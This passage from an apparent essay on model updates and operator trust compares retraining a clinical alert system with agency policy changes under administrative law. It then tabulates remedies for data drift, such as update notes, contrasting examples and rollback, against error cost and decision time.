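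A policy change needs a more detailed justification when the new policy rests on factual findings that contradict earlier ones, or when people have come to rely heavily on the old policy. Both conditions apply to the hospital alert. Its developers have found that a fast pulse is no longer a dependable sign of deterioration, and nurses have learned to check the pulse first.

By this standard, the hospital could switch from heart rate to breathing rate, but it could not leave the old text on the screen as if nothing had changed. The sample update card would mostly meet the standard because it includes notice of the change, the reason for it and a warning for people who relied on the old version. The standard also fits Schauer's view of reasons as commitments.

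Operators also need to be told about a change before they are held to it. When the same dispute returned to the Supreme Court in 2012, the Court set aside the commission's findings against Fox and another broadcaster because the commission had not given them fair notice before the broadcasts. Similarly, a hospital shouldn't discipline a nurse for missing patient A if it told her about the update only afterwards.

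The comparison between agency policy changes and model updates has two limits. Agency officials can state why they changed a policy, while developers may know only that they retrained a model on newer data. A hospital should also require more of developers than the Court requires of agencies, because it can test whether a new version is better before patients depend on it.

### Matching the remedy to the work

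The best remedy depends on how fast the data drift, how serious an error would be and how long the operator has for each decision. Few experiments have compared the remedies, so the matches in this table are judgements based on how each one works.

| Remedy | Pace of drift | Cost of an error | Time per decision | Tested on people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag changed decisions | Slow | High | A minute or more | Apparently not |
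| Explain why versions differ on a case | Slow | High | Several minutes | Apparently not |
| Constrain retraining | Slow to moderate | High | Seconds | Indirectly: new errors hurt CAJA's players |
| Enforce old explanations as rules | Almost none | Low, unless experts have confirmed the old decisions | Seconds | Apparently not |
| Update notes | Slow enough for monthly releases or fewer | Any | Any, if operators read them beforehand | Apparently not in this form |
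| Contrasting examples | Slow enough for training sessions | High | Any, if operators see them beforehand | Yes, with 280 people in a gridworld |
| Scheduled releases and approved change plans | Slow to moderate, and fairly predictable | High | Any | Apparently not |
| Rollback | Any, if errors come to light quickly | High | Any | Apparently not |

The invented hospital has slow drift, serious errors and nurses with little time. It should do most of its preparation before the release, by penalizing new errors in training, checking the new text, and showing nurses patients like A and B. At the bedside, the screen needs to show only a correct reason and perhaps a short flag for the first few weeks. A full explanation of why the new version disagrees with the old one would be more practical for a bank officer who spends an hour on a loan application. A shop that recommends films can update its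 system every day and say little about it, because a bad recommendation does almost no harm.

None of these remedies works well when the data drift quickly, errors do serious harm and operators have only seconds to decide. Frequent updates would leave no time to train operators, and less frequent ones would leave the system out of date. It is then safer to rely less on operators' knowledge of the system, for example by having a doctor review every high lactate result within the hour, whether or not the system raises an alert.
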